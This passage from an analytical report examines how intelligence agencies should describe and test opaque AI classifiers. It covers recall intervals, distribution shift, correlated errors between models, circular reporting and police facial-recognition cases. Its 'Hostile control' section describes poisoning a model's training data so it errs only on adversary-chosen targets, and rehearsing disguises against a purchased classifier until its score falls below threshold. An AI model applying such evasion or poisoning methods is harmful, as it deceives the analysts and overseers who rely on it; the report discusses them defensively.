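A developer is unlikely to have 100 confirmed biological weapons sites for a test. If there were only 10 and the classifier flagged 9, the developer could report a recall of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval (using Wilson's method, which suits small samples) would run from about 60% to 98%. A classifier that finds only 60% of sites in the long run would still flag at least 9 out of 10 in about one test in 20. If the classifier flagged 90 out of 100 sites, the interval would narrow to between 83% and 94%.

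This uncertainty makes little difference to the assessment of the flagged building. If the country has 10 real sites and 50 false flags, precision is 11% at 60% recall and 16% at 98% recall, so the flag is probably wrong in either case.

Uncertainty about the recall matters much more for the unflagged buildings than for the flagged ones. If the recall is 98%, the classifier will probably find all ten sites. If it is 60%, the classifier will miss about four of them, and a report that treats the unflagged buildings as clear would be badly mistaken. A judgment that the country has only one suspected site relies on the recall, so its descriptor needs to include the recall's interval.

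The rate of false flags has the bigger effect on precision, and it is easier to measure because innocent buildings are plentiful. If the testers found 50 false flags among 1,000 innocent buildings, the 95% interval for the rate is 3.8% to 6.5%. The precision in the country would then be between 12% and 19%, if the recall is 90%. An agency that can't find more weapons sites can still improve its estimate of precision a good deal by testing the model on more vaccine plants.

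These intervals reflect only random sampling error. They are valid only if the known sites are a random sample of the sites the classifier will be used on, which is seldom true for weapons programmes.

### Why weapons programmes are hard to test on

Few states have run biological weapons programmes, and fewer still have let outsiders confirm the locations, so confirmed examples are scarce. Examples of other military targets are scarce too. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 article in Defense One, notes that developers of driverless cars can collect more pictures of pedestrians, but Chinese and Russian surface-to-air missiles are much harder to photograph from many angles. Developers may turn to artificial images, but *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of software that recognises targets in radar images, warns that differences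 between simulated and measured data often limit how far simulation can help.

The ten known sites may also be in the training data, because the developers also needed examples of real sites. If so, a good result on those sites would show only that the classifier had learned to recognise them. If the developers set five aside for testing, the interval becomes even wider and the classifier has half as many examples to learn from.

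Concealment biases the sample as well as shrinking it. Agencies can test only on sites that somebody has discovered, which are likely to be the ones their owners hid badly. The classifier's recall on well-hidden sites could be much lower than 90%, and no test on known sites would reveal it. Some of the "innocent" buildings in the other half of the test set may also be weapons sites that nobody has found. If the classifier flagged one, the testers would count a correct flag as an error.

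Methods also change. Iraq's large programme before 1991 used fixed buildings, and analysts later feared that it had moved into trucks. If they had been right, a classifier with an excellent record on fixed plants would have been no use for finding the new programme. A state that learns how inspectors found its last plant has good reason to build the next one differently, so old sites gradually become a poorer guide to new ones.

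An agency that instead built up a record in use would learn something about the classifier's precision but almost nothing about its recall. Inspectors, defectors or a change of government sometimes reveal what a building was for, but the agency will mostly investigate buildings that the classifier flagged, and probably the most suspicious-looking of those. Nobody would visit the 951 unflagged buildings, so the agency wouldn't find out which of them the classifier had missed.

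### When the images change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers tested a model on and the data people use it on. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes several types. In one, the mix of categories changes but each category looks the same as before. The move from the even test set to the country is an example, and an analyst who has a base rate can correct for it with arithmetic. In another type, the inputs look different, although the right label for each would be the same. The error rates may then change too, and only a new test can measure the new rates.

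If the classifier were used in a region where ordinary food plants have high walls and large ventilation units, false flags might double to 10% of innocent buildings. With 10 real sites and 1,000 innocent buildings, it would produce 9 correct flags and 100 false ones, so precision would fall from 15% to 8%. The analyst could not detect this drop from the flags alone.

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental program that recognised missiles and had performed well under ideal conditions. Its original data came from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25% of the time.

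The 90% in this example was how often the program's own confidence implied that it was right, and the 25% came from a test, though people sometimes cite the figures as a fall from 90% in testing to 25% in the field. The correct version is in some ways more worrying for an analyst, because the program's confidence gave no hint of the failure. But Simpson gave no figure for the original conditions, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the case doesn't show which change caused the failure.

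In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained networks to tell 40 types of civilian vehicle apart in radar images. With the amount of training data fixed, accuracy depended mainly on how far the radar's angle was from the nearest angle in training. It averaged 57% with a gap of 15 degrees, 39% with 30 degrees and 26% with 45 degrees. Networks trained on a single angle scored between 83% and 89% at that angle.

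Changing the surroundings reduced accuracy even more. A network trained on vehicles photographed on sandstone and bare soil scored 96.8% on other images from those places, but 22.8% on images from a factory area, a city and woodland. Shaya then blanked out parts of the images to see what the network had learned. When training and test images came from the same scenes, a network could identify the type of vehicle 63.3% of the time with the vehicle removed from the picture, compared with 2.5% for guessing. On new scenes, removing the background and leaving only the vehicle raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%, so the background had been causing errors. If most confirmed weapons sites in the vendor's data were in deserts, its classifier might partly be detecting deserts, and a test on more sites from the same deserts would not reveal this.

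Another of Shaya's results seems relevant to rare targets. When most types of vehicle had training images at the angle used in the test and a few did not, the networks correctly identified only 9.0% of those few at a gap of 45 degrees. When no type had such images, the figure was 22.4%. The networks assigned most of the under-documented vehicles to the well-documented types. Weapons sites are by far the least documented type of building in any collection, so a classifier might tend to label an unfamiliar one a food plant. However, this extrapolates from vehicles to buildings, and the results don't support a numerical estimate of the effect.

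Models show similar losses on optical satellite images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, the parts of models that turn pictures into numbers, by training a simple classifier on top of each. Averaged over four sets of satellite and aerial images, accuracy was 84% on clean images. It fell to 34% at the third of five levels of simulated cloud and 15% at the worst. Motion blur reduced accuracy less, to 66% at the third level.

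Almost every model became overconfident, and more so as the images got worse. Two common methods of correcting confidence scores failed to prevent this. The researchers also tried setting aside the least confident outputs, as an agency might do to have a human review them, but too many wrong outputs had high confidence for this to work. A threshold of 0.8 therefore offers little protection against errors on unfamiliar images. In any case, the score of 0.91 can be read as a 91% chance of a weapons site only if someone has checked that about 91% of buildings with such scores turn out to be weapons sites.

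Neither study shows how the vendor's product would perform. Shaya worked with radar, and Lehmann and colleagues simulated cloud and did not retrain the encoders, whereas a vendor can train on real cloudy images. The six-week composite may also have been a way to avoid cloud. But both studies found losses much larger than the doubling of false flags in the example.

An agency has some defence if it can detect unfamiliar inputs. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2024) notes that Earth-observation models deployed around the world often encounter such inputs, and that performance suffers most in regions with little data. Its method uses the model's internal activity as it processes an image to estimate whether the image resembles the familiar data. The method matched the best existing ones in tests on two collections of images. A warning next to the score would help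 the analyst, but the agency would need access to the model's internals, which a vendor may refuse.

### Hostile control

The errors described so far were accidental. Asset validation also includes checking whether an informant is under hostile control, and the same check applies to a model. An adversary may change what the camera records, with a decoy or a false roof, or tamper with the model's training data. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report on military AI, lists susceptibility to manipulation among the weaknesses that distinguish machine learning from older rule-based software.

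A good record is weak evidence that a source is not a double agent or that a model has not been tampered with. An intelligence service that runs a double agent lets him hand over true reports so that his victims will trust the false one. A model with tampered training data could similarly be right about nearly every building and wrong about the few that the adversary cares about. Those few would hardly affect its error rates, and ordinary test sets might not include any of them. Relying on precision and recall means assuming that nobody has picked the exceptions on purpose.

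Commercial products carry an extra risk because an adversary may be able to practice deceiving them, which it can't do with a human source. If it can buy the classifier or a close copy, it can test disguises until the score drops below 0.8, without recruiting anyone or touching the vendor's data. It might also learn how to make a bakery score 0.91 and waste the agency's time.

The agency should find out where the training images and labels came from and who could alter them, much as it would ask whom an informant has been meeting. It can also assemble test images the vendor has never handled, including some of buildings the agency has disguised itself. If it hasn't done these things, it should say so in the descriptor, because a reader who sees only a recall of 90% may assume that figure holds against an opponent trying to lower it.

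### Why a new version starts again

A classifier's test record, like that of Goldman's espresso machine, is a guide to future performance only if the machine stays the same. Retraining can change weights throughout the model, which may change how it classifies any particular type of building. Version 4.3 might stop mistaking cold stores for weapons plants and start mistaking breweries for them. Its overall accuracy could rise while its accuracy in the one country the analyst follows fell.

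The error rates for version 4.2 therefore don't apply to version 4.3. On the letter scale for sources, version 4.3 goes back to F, although the developer's earlier work gives some reason to expect it to perform similarly. A higher score on clean test images is not enough to show that it is better. Lehmann and colleagues found that the ranking of their 16 encoders on clean images held only partly under moderate cloud, and that knowing which encoder had the most accurate confidence scores on clean images was almost no help in predicting which would have them under cloud.

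When a model is updated, its record is quick to rebuild. An informant with a new job may need years to prove himself again, but an agency can run the old and new versions on the same buildings in an afternoon and look at every case where they differ. It should keep those buildings secret from the vendor, who could otherwise train the next version on them, and the test would then measure memorization.

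Some changes can make a model's test record out of date without changing its version number. If the vendor raises the threshold to 0.95, the model will produce fewer false flags and fewer hits, so the old precision and recall no longer apply. Buying images from a different satellite company or making composites differently may also change the results. The developer of a free chatbot may replace the model without telling anyone, in which case earlier tests are weak evidence about later answers.

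An older flag is still graded by the test record of the model version that produced it. If the agency tests version 4.3 in June, the results do not belong in the endnote for a flag that version 4.2 produced in March.

### The performance facts a descriptor needs

The draft descriptor for the flagged building listed precision and recall as "NOT DISCLOSED". If the agency had tested the classifier itself and got the invented results above, it could replace those words with the following.

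| Fact | Entry for the flagged building |
|---|---|
| Test set | 10 confirmed sites and 1,000 innocent buildings, 100 of them vaccine plants, food laboratories or similar; none from this country; no disguised buildings |
| Base rate | About 1% in the test; unknown in this country |
| Recall | 9 of 10 sites (95% interval 60% to 98%) |
| False flags | 50 of 1,000 innocent buildings (3.8% to 6.5%); 41 of the 100 most similar to this one |
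| Date | Month and year of the test, and the period that the images cover |
| Version | 4.2, with the threshold at 0.8 |
| Tester | The agency's own test office, using images that the vendor had not seen |

Reports should give counts along with percentages, because readers who see "9 of 10" can tell how little evidence lies behind the 90%. The entry for the test set should mention any known differences between the test and the case at hand, such as region, sensor or season. Shaya recommends giving the gap in viewing angle next to any accuracy figure, along with the results of the tests that removed the target or its background. Agencies could adopt that for satellite images without much trouble.

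It matters who tested the model because a vendor gains from a high figure and can choose the test buildings. Under ICD 206, an analyst who gets the flag from another agency can't simply write a better descriptor, so whoever tests the model should attach these facts to every flag it produces.

Few policymakers will work out the precision from such a table, so the analyst should do it for them in the main text. For this building, the analyst could write that if the country has 10 such sites among about 1,000 other buildings, roughly 15 in 100 flags would be correct, and that if it has only one, fewer than 2 in 100 would be. The analyst should not call the other buildings "similar-looking", because the 5% rate comes mostly from houses, schools and warehouses. If they were all industrial plants like this one, the classifier would wrongly flag about 410 of them, and only about 2 in 100 flags would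 be correct even with 10 real sites.

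## Using the output only as a lead

A stricter rule would let an opaque output start an inquiry but not support a judgment. Under this lead-only rule, the flag on the building could justify ordering new photographs, searching customs records or asking an informant what goes on there. It could not count as a reason to believe the site makes weapons until an independent source had confirmed it. ODNI does not require this, since it assumes in its rules on citing AI outputs that a judgment may depend on one. But several American police departments have adopted a lead-only rule for facial recognition, and reporters and lawyers have documented how well officers have followed it.

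### Scores that are hard to combine with other evidence

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, Rudin argues that black boxes are unsuitable for high-stakes decisions even when they come with explanations. The explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would make the original model unnecessary, but if the two agree only 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong and the user doesn't know which ones.

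Rudin's point about outside information matters more for intelligence. Some American judges see a risk score from COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The score doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin thinks many may not know this. An analyst has the same problem with the score of 0.91. Suppose a photograph taken from the street shows ventilation units that would be unusual for a food plant. The photograph adds little if the score already reflects those units, as seen from above, but it may add a lot if the score doesn't. Analysts spend much of their time combining different kinds of evidence, which is hard to do with a score whose basis they can't see.

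Rudin recommends using models that people can read, rather than keeping black boxes and treating their outputs as leads. She reports that a three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. Satellite images are a harder case, and she grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, where it is also less clear what would make a model interpretable. She accepts that black boxes can help in the exploratory stage of a project, which is similar to using their outputs only as leads.

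In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) found much the same view among 16 senior British officials in a simulated election-security crisis that used fictitious outputs from a classifier. The UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and signals agency, GCHQ, commissioned the study. The officials thought the outputs useful for triggering an investigation, but wanted corroboration from sources that people could interpret before taking high-stakes action. The exercise shows what made officials comfortable, but not whether their caution led to better decisions. The researchers expect the demand for corroboration to weaken as AI becomes familiar, which is a reason to write the rule down instead of relying on officials' unease.

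Writers in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* give further reasons for caution. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, and that analysts short of time may accept them uncritically. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that generative AI works best with plenty of reliable data, whereas the information available on intelligence problems is usually incomplete and contradictory.

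### What the rule costs

One objection is that the rule throws away information. A building flagged by the classifier has a 15% chance of being a real site, compared with about 1% for a building picked at random. Fifteen percent is too low to call the site probable, but a policymaker would want to hear about a 15% chance of a biological weapons plant.

The rule also delays warning. If the classifier flags 59 buildings in the country and the agency can investigate five a month, investigating them all will take a year, and a real site will go uninvestigated for six months on average. The Cipher Brief notes that software can produce a correlation in seconds while the analyst waits hours or days for validation. Hughes and colleagues similarly note that manual corroboration can use up all the time the software saved. One of their interviewees feared that failing to use AI on growing volumes of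 data could itself lead to "intelligence failure".

At least one US agency already goes further than the rule would allow. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) circulates products that no person has touched, labeled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The label indicates whether software interpreted the image or only distributed the product. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said it lets commanders and the president ask further questions and understand the risk, though he thought a human might still need to double-check for work such as targeting and warning. The agency also uses AI for leads. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes its Maven system as directing analysts to unusual activity.

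Much of the objection disappears if the rule covers judgments but not warnings. An agency could tell readers at once that it has an unconfirmed lead with a 15% chance of being right, and withhold any judgment that the site is a weapons plant, which 15% wouldn't justify anyway. The rule would do harm if a model had a tested precision of, say, 95% in that country and no other source was available. Supporters of grading by record could then fairly complain that analysts were ignoring good evidence, but nobody has such a record for secret weapons sites.

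A lead-only rule also leaves the 951 unflagged buildings unexamined if analysts investigate only those the software flags. Hughes and colleagues compare this to searching the same haystack repeatedly instead of the whole field. An agency could reduce the problem by investigating a few unflagged buildings at random.

### Lead-only rules in police departments

Facial recognition software compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database, often of mug shots, and returns the faces that look most similar. It may return lookalikes even if the person is not in the database. Police policies therefore tend to call a match a lead. In St. Louis, the policy warns officers that results are "nonscientific" and "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision".

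The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined whether officers follow such policies. Reporters identified 75 departments that use the software, and 40 shared records of cases in which it led to arrests. Of these, 23 gave enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the 23 had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

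The Post counted departments, not arrests, and its 23 departments were not a random sample, so its figures do not show how often officers skip corroboration. No one knows how many searches police run, either. The Post found eight people whom police wrongfully arrested after a match. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), later listed 14, including seven of the Post's eight, so the two lists together contain 15 people. Police also credit the technology with solving difficult cases. Federal investigators used it after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, along with phone locations, social media posts and other evidence, and won more than 1,200 convictions.

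Christopher Gatlin's case shows how a lead can come to be treated as proof. Two men had beaten a security guard at a train station near St. Louis. After months without a suspect, a detective ran a blurred still of a man in a hood and surgical mask against more than 250,000 mug shots, and Gatlin was one of several results. Detectives then showed six photographs to the guard, who had a brain injury and said he remembered almost nothing. He first pointed to another man, then chose Gatlin after an officer encouraged him to picture the men in stocking caps. Police had no other evidence, and Gatlin took more than two years to clear his name.

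The complaint hid the weakness by stating only that Gatlin "has been identified", which is as uninformative as writing "imagery indicates" when the source is the classifier's flag. Biometric Update, summarising the Post's findings, reports that officers often chose wording that obscured the software's role. A lead-only rule is hard to enforce if supervisors, prosecutors and judges can't tell that the evidence began as a lead.

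### How a match contaminates the check that follows

The detectives in St. Louis could say that a witness had corroborated the match by picking the same man, but the software had already selected him for his resemblance to the attacker. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told the Post that a witness may be unable to tell such a lookalike from the real culprit.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a witness picks a guilty suspect from a lineup 60% of the time, and an innocent suspect whom police found through a car registration 10% of the time. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by 6. If the innocent suspect is instead a lookalike chosen by the software, the witness might pick him 50% of the time, and being picked multiplies the odds by only 1.2. The second lineup adds little because it mostly repeats the software's finding that the suspect looks like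 the culprit.

Pressure from the police is a separate problem. An officer who doesn't know which photograph shows the suspect can't steer the witness towards it, so a blind lineup would have prevented some of what happened to Gatlin. It would not have helped with the resemblance, which can mislead even a careful witness whom nobody has prompted. Resemblance can mislead experts too. A trained image examiner wrongly picked Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in 2020 over stolen watches, out of hundreds of results and later praised the match in his facial hair and lips.

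Williams sued, and Detroit settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and a change of policy. According to the ACLU of Michigan, which was on Williams's side, police may not arrest anyone based only on a match, or on a match followed by a lineup. They may hold a lineup after a match only if independent and reliable evidence already links the suspect to the crime. The settlement also requires an audit of all cases since 2017 in which police used the technology to get an arrest warrant (ACLU, 2024). If the only evidence was a match, or a match and a lineup, police must inform the prosecutor. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

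Most lead-only policies ask for corroboration without specifying what counts, but Detroit's rules out the inadequate check that people are most tempted to use. An intelligence agency would need a similar exclusion. An imagery analyst who looks at the flagged building and agrees that it resembles a weapons plant is in the same position as the witness, because the classifier selected the building for that resemblance. A better check would use evidence other than the building's appearance, such as purchase records, air samples, or a report from an informant who had not heard of the flag.

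### When a second source counts

Here, two sources are independent if their errors are unrelated. The second source must be no more likely to raise a false alarm about an innocent building because the first did, and no more likely to miss a real site because the first missed it. If A and B are the two flags, then P(B | A, innocent) = P(B | innocent), and the same holds for real sites. Independent sources may still agree most of the time, because both are usually right.

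Suppose the agency buys a second classifier that, like the first, flags 90% of real sites and 5% of innocent buildings. In the country with 10 real sites and 1,000 innocent buildings, the first classifier flagged 9 real sites and 50 innocent buildings. The table shows how many of those 59 the second classifier would also flag, on average.

| | First flag alone | Second model independent | Second model shares errors |
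|---|---|---|---|
| Real sites flagged | 9 | 8.1 (90% of 9) | 8.55 (95% of 9) |
| Innocent buildings flagged | 50 | 2.5 (5% of 50) | 30 (60% of 50) |
| Chance that the site is real | 15% | 76% | 22% |

The site is probably real after an independent second flag, but it is still probably innocent if the second flag comes from a model that shares most of the first one's errors.

The two versions of the second model could be advertised with the same accuracy figures, because each flags 90% of all real sites and 5% of all innocent buildings. They differ only in which innocent buildings they flag. Testing the first and second models separately can't show how many false flags they share. The agency has to run both models on the same buildings and count how many of the first model's 50 false flags the second one repeats.

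If the second model does not flag the building, the chance that the first model's flag is correct falls from 15% to about 2%, whether or not the models share errors. An agency with two similar classifiers can therefore use the second to set leads aside, though it is a poor way to confirm them.

Even 76% is too high for two models that both classify buildings by their exteriors. Most of the first classifier's false flags were vaccine plants, food laboratories and similar buildings. It wrongly flagged 41% of these, compared with 1% of houses, schools and warehouses. If the second model had the same error rates but was otherwise unrelated to the first, it would repeat about 17 of the 50 false flags because those buildings are hard to classify from above. The chance that a building with two flags was flagged correctly would then be 32%.

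### How often different models make the same mistake

The published measurements cited here come mostly from language models, so they only suggest how two image classifiers would behave. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above the random rate is expected, because some wrong answers seem plausible to any model. But models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and accurate models tended to share errors even without such a link.

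Buying two AI products may not give a customer two independent sources. Google's text-unicorn and a model from another company, Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models, so a customer would have had good reason to treat them as separate sources.

If two classifiers can only flag a building or not flag it, they give the same answer whenever both are wrong, so what matters is how often they are wrong together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for models that judge which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together at 7.7 times the rate expected of independent judges. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The invented example,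 in which the second model repeats 60% of the first model's false flags, is plausible because its correlation on innocent buildings is similar, at 0.58.

Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r the average correlation. Their three frontier models count as about 1.4 independent judges, and ten judges they built from five smaller models count as 3.5. *Hidden Clones* (2026) applies the same formula to models that interpret images and text together. A family of near-identical models counts as about one vote, however many models it contains.

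Using models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. On the same test, frontier models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models from Google. Pairing a frontier model with a small open one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A majority vote of 11 mixed models was correct in 91.5% of cases, slightly below the 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies.

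Models may make the same errors partly because the same questions are hard for all of them. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), which tested models playing the cooperative card game Hanabi, shared difficulty alone predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. Mixing different models did not remove this effect. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that models of the same family were not distinguishably more alike in their errors than other models, and could not establish whether the shared errors came from similar training text or from the questions themselves. Two classifiers from unrelated companies may therefore still misclassify the same vaccine plant.

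Taking a vote among models does not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Pfaff advises analysts to use several models alongside human judgment, and Hughes and colleagues also suggest comparing outputs across models. This is a sensible way to find disagreements, but an analyst should not report agreement between models as independent corroboration.

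Forecasting is closer to what analysts do, and the correlation there looks even higher. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions about events with known outcomes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. Some of this correlation comes from how Spiro measured errors. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcomes are the same for both. The models are also old, so the exact figure deserves less weight than the direction of the result.

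### When an output returns as its own confirmation

In circular reporting, a claim passes through other people's reports and comes back to its origin looking like a second source. Western services confirmed one another's claims about Iraq in this way in 2002. With a classifier, it could happen as follows:

1. The classifier flags the building, and an analyst reports a "suspected biological weapons site".
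2. A liaison service enters the site in its own database without mentioning the classifier.
3. A second analyst, or a search tool that summarises documents, finds the entry and reports that a foreign service also suspects the building.
4. The vendor collects lists of suspected sites as training data, and version 4.3 raises the building's score to 0.97.

After the fourth step there seem to be four sources, but the chance that the site is real is still 15%. The liaison service would have copied the entry whether or not the building was a weapons plant, so the entry isn't evidence either way. The new score would mislead anyone who took it for an independent assessment. Hughes and colleagues describe this kind of loop, in which a biased model influences the collection of similarly biased data and then becomes more confident in its predictions.

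Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, where she had never been. Yu and Wessler report that a bank investigator told police in one county that someone had identified her "using facial recognition software". To police in two other counties, the investigator wrote only that the culprit was "recognized" as Williams, "a suspect in" the first county's investigation. The later messages presented one unverified match as a recognition and a criminal inquiry, with no sign that either came from the software.

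Analysts should catch this if everyone follows the rule on citing original sources, because the second analyst would have to trace the liaison entry to the flag. Dates help when the chain of citations is incomplete. A customs record from the year before the flag can't have been derived from it, but anything written afterwards might have been. A record that predates the flag may still mislead if analysts found it only because they searched this building's files unusually hard. They can check by searching the files of a few unflagged plants just as thoroughly to see whether similar records turn up.

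### What the source summary statement should say

To say in the source summary statement whether two models corroborate each other, an analyst needs to know what they share.

Training data is the likeliest overlap in weapons intelligence. Confirmed biological weapons sites are so scarce that any two developers have probably learned from the same few. The base model is another. Two companies may have trained their classifiers on top of the same public image encoder, and its blind spots would carry over to both products. Shared imagery matters because a false roof or a patch of cloud in one set of photographs can mislead every model that scores them. If two classifiers had flagged the building, the statement might read:

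> Two commercial classifiers flagged this building. Both scored images from the same satellite and the same six weeks, so a decoy could have misled both. Their makers started from the same public image encoder and don't disclose their training data, which probably overlap. When the agency ran both classifiers on 1,000 innocent buildings, the second repeated 30 of the first one's 50 false flags, so its flag adds little. A liaison service also lists the building, but its entry is based on the first classifier's flag. Only overhead imagery indicates what the building is for.

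Often the makers will disclose none of this, and nobody will have tested the two products together. The analyst should then write that the products' independence is UNKNOWN. In the example, the chance that the site is real could be from 15%, if the second product is a relabelled copy of the first, to 76%, if the two are fully independent. Because that range is so wide, the agency should run the joint test before anyone describes the second flag as corroboration.

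## Whether source grades and descriptions work

An analyst can describe a source accurately and still mislead a reader who understands the words differently. All four approaches to opaque outputs run this risk, because in each, one person describes the evidence and another decides how much to rely on it. Researchers have tested the letter-and-number scale on military officers and intelligence analysts since the 1960s, so it is a good place to look for evidence on how well such descriptions work.

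### How raters assign the grades

Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) examined the ratings on reports in a US Army field exercise. According to Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, fewer than half of the reports had ratings. Of those ratings, 87% paired a letter with the number of the same rank, as in A1 or C3, and 74% were B2.

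The matching doesn't prove that the raters were careless. The Army's manual based the letter mainly on how often a source's earlier reports had turned out to be true, so good sources should earn better numbers than bad ones, even from a rater who judges the source and the report separately. The B2s are more worrying, because if three in four graded reports are "usually reliable" and "probably true", the grades do little to help readers decide which ones to doubt. Most of the reports in the exercise may have deserved a B2, but an officer with no time to think about the grade would probably have given them a B2 too.

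In a follow-up, Baker and Mace compared the grades that officers on an intelligence course gave with the school's own answers. The letters differed about one time in seven and the numbers about half the time. Giving the officers a flow diagram of simple questions did not improve their ratings. This suggests that ICD 206's list of factors, or a longer list for AI, may not by itself make analysts' descriptions consistent.

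Using several raters may help more. When trained raters scored reports on hypothetical cases against the ICD 203 standards, their individual scores were unreliable, but the averages across raters had good to excellent reliability. The researchers advised using at least three raters. An agency could try averaging source grades in the same way. This would reduce random disagreement but wouldn't correct a habit that all the raters share, such as writing B2.

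### What officers took the grades to mean

Samet's own experiment examined how 37 Army captains read grades. The captains were near the end of an intelligence course, and 16 of them had never used the scale before it. In a quiz on the wording of the grades, they filled in an average of 64% of the missing words correctly. They then reread the manual and kept it with them for the remaining tasks, which they did twice, two weeks apart.

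Samet asked captains how likely a report was to be true if they knew only one half of its grade. Their answers ranged from 40% to 80% both for a "fairly reliable" source and for "possibly true" information. At least one captain gave a source that was "not usually reliable" a 70% chance of being right.

The captains agreed much more closely on the order of the grades. When they gave probabilities for 25 combinations of letter and number, the average correlation between two captains' rankings was 0.89. The scale therefore seems adequate for deciding which of two reports to read first. It is much less useful when a decision depends on how likely a report is to be true, because one reader may take a grade to mean 40% and another may take it to mean 80%.

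Individual captains weren't entirely consistent either. In one task, they had to choose between two reports, such as one graded A3 and one graded C1, each predicting an attack on a different camp. In about a third of cases, a captain's choice either conflicted with the probabilities he gave later or could not be checked against them because he had given both grades the same probability.

The number influenced the captains more than the letter did. A number one step worse reduced their probability estimates about as much as a letter two steps worse. On average, they gave E1, a confirmed report from an unreliable source, about a 75% chance of being true, and A5, an improbable report from a completely reliable source, less than 40%. All but two said they would choose the number if they could have only one half of the grade.

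This is reasonable if the confirmation is independent, because a confirmed report is probably true whoever delivered it. But Samet pointed out that several sources might confirm one another by all reporting the same improbable thing. Two classifiers might both mistake the same vaccine plant for a weapons site, for example, and a rater who did not know that they share errors might grade the flag 1. The preference for the number is also a problem for supporters of tested records, because a model's record belongs in the letter. Readers like these captains would give that record less weight than whether the output fits what analysts already believe.

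By the end, after seeing a summary of how the group interpreted the grades, the captains rated the scale slightly below "slightly adequate", down from slightly above it. Only 13 thought they could judge the letter and the number independently, and 21 wanted a single scale instead. If there were a single scale, 29 wanted it to use numbers, alone or with words.

Samet suggested replacing both halves of the grade with a single probability that the report is true, based on everything known about it, including the source's measured record. This would remove the ambiguity of "fairly reliable", but when the source is an opaque model, the reader couldn't tell how much of the probability came from the model. The classifier's flag on the building means a 15% chance of a weapons site if the analyst knows nothing else, but 82% if earlier evidence had already put the chance at one in five. A reader who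 sees only "82%" may count that earlier evidence a second time. The analyst should report the classifier's error rates along with the final probability.

### Experiments with working analysts

Samet's captains were students, and experienced analysts might do better. But in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, Irwin and Mandel (2019) argue that the methods themselves "mask rather than effectively guide subjectivity". Because a grade of B2 looks like a measurement, readers can easily forget that someone had to decide what "usually" meant in "usually reliable". Irwin and Mandel would replace rigid, all-purpose scales with flexible guidelines suited to the context.

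In 2023 Mandel and colleagues reported two experiments with a total of 57 analysts. The analysts estimated how likely information with various grades was to be accurate, and rated some of the grades twice. Their two answers differed more when one part of the grade was high and the other low, as in A5 or E1. If this result holds, the scale would be least dependable in the cases that justify having two separate ratings.

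A reanalysis has weakened this result. The original measure of error favoured answers close to 0% or 100%, which matching grades such as A1 and E5 attract. When researchers instead used a measure that slightly penalises extreme answers, the matching grades lost their advantage. The researchers also compared the mismatched grades with C3, which should attract middling answers too. Analysts' answers for C3 were significantly more consistent than those for E1, but not significantly more consistent than those for A5. It is still unclear whether mismatched grades confuse readers.

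A larger experiment tested 74 analysts, 52 Canadian and 22 British. They saw grades without reports and used sliders to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it. Unlike Samet's captains, they gave the letter and the number about equal weight on most of these questions, but the letter mattered more for trustworthiness, even though that question was about the information and not the source. The same grade may therefore give a policymaker a different impression depending on whether they are judging the information's trustworthiness or its accuracy.

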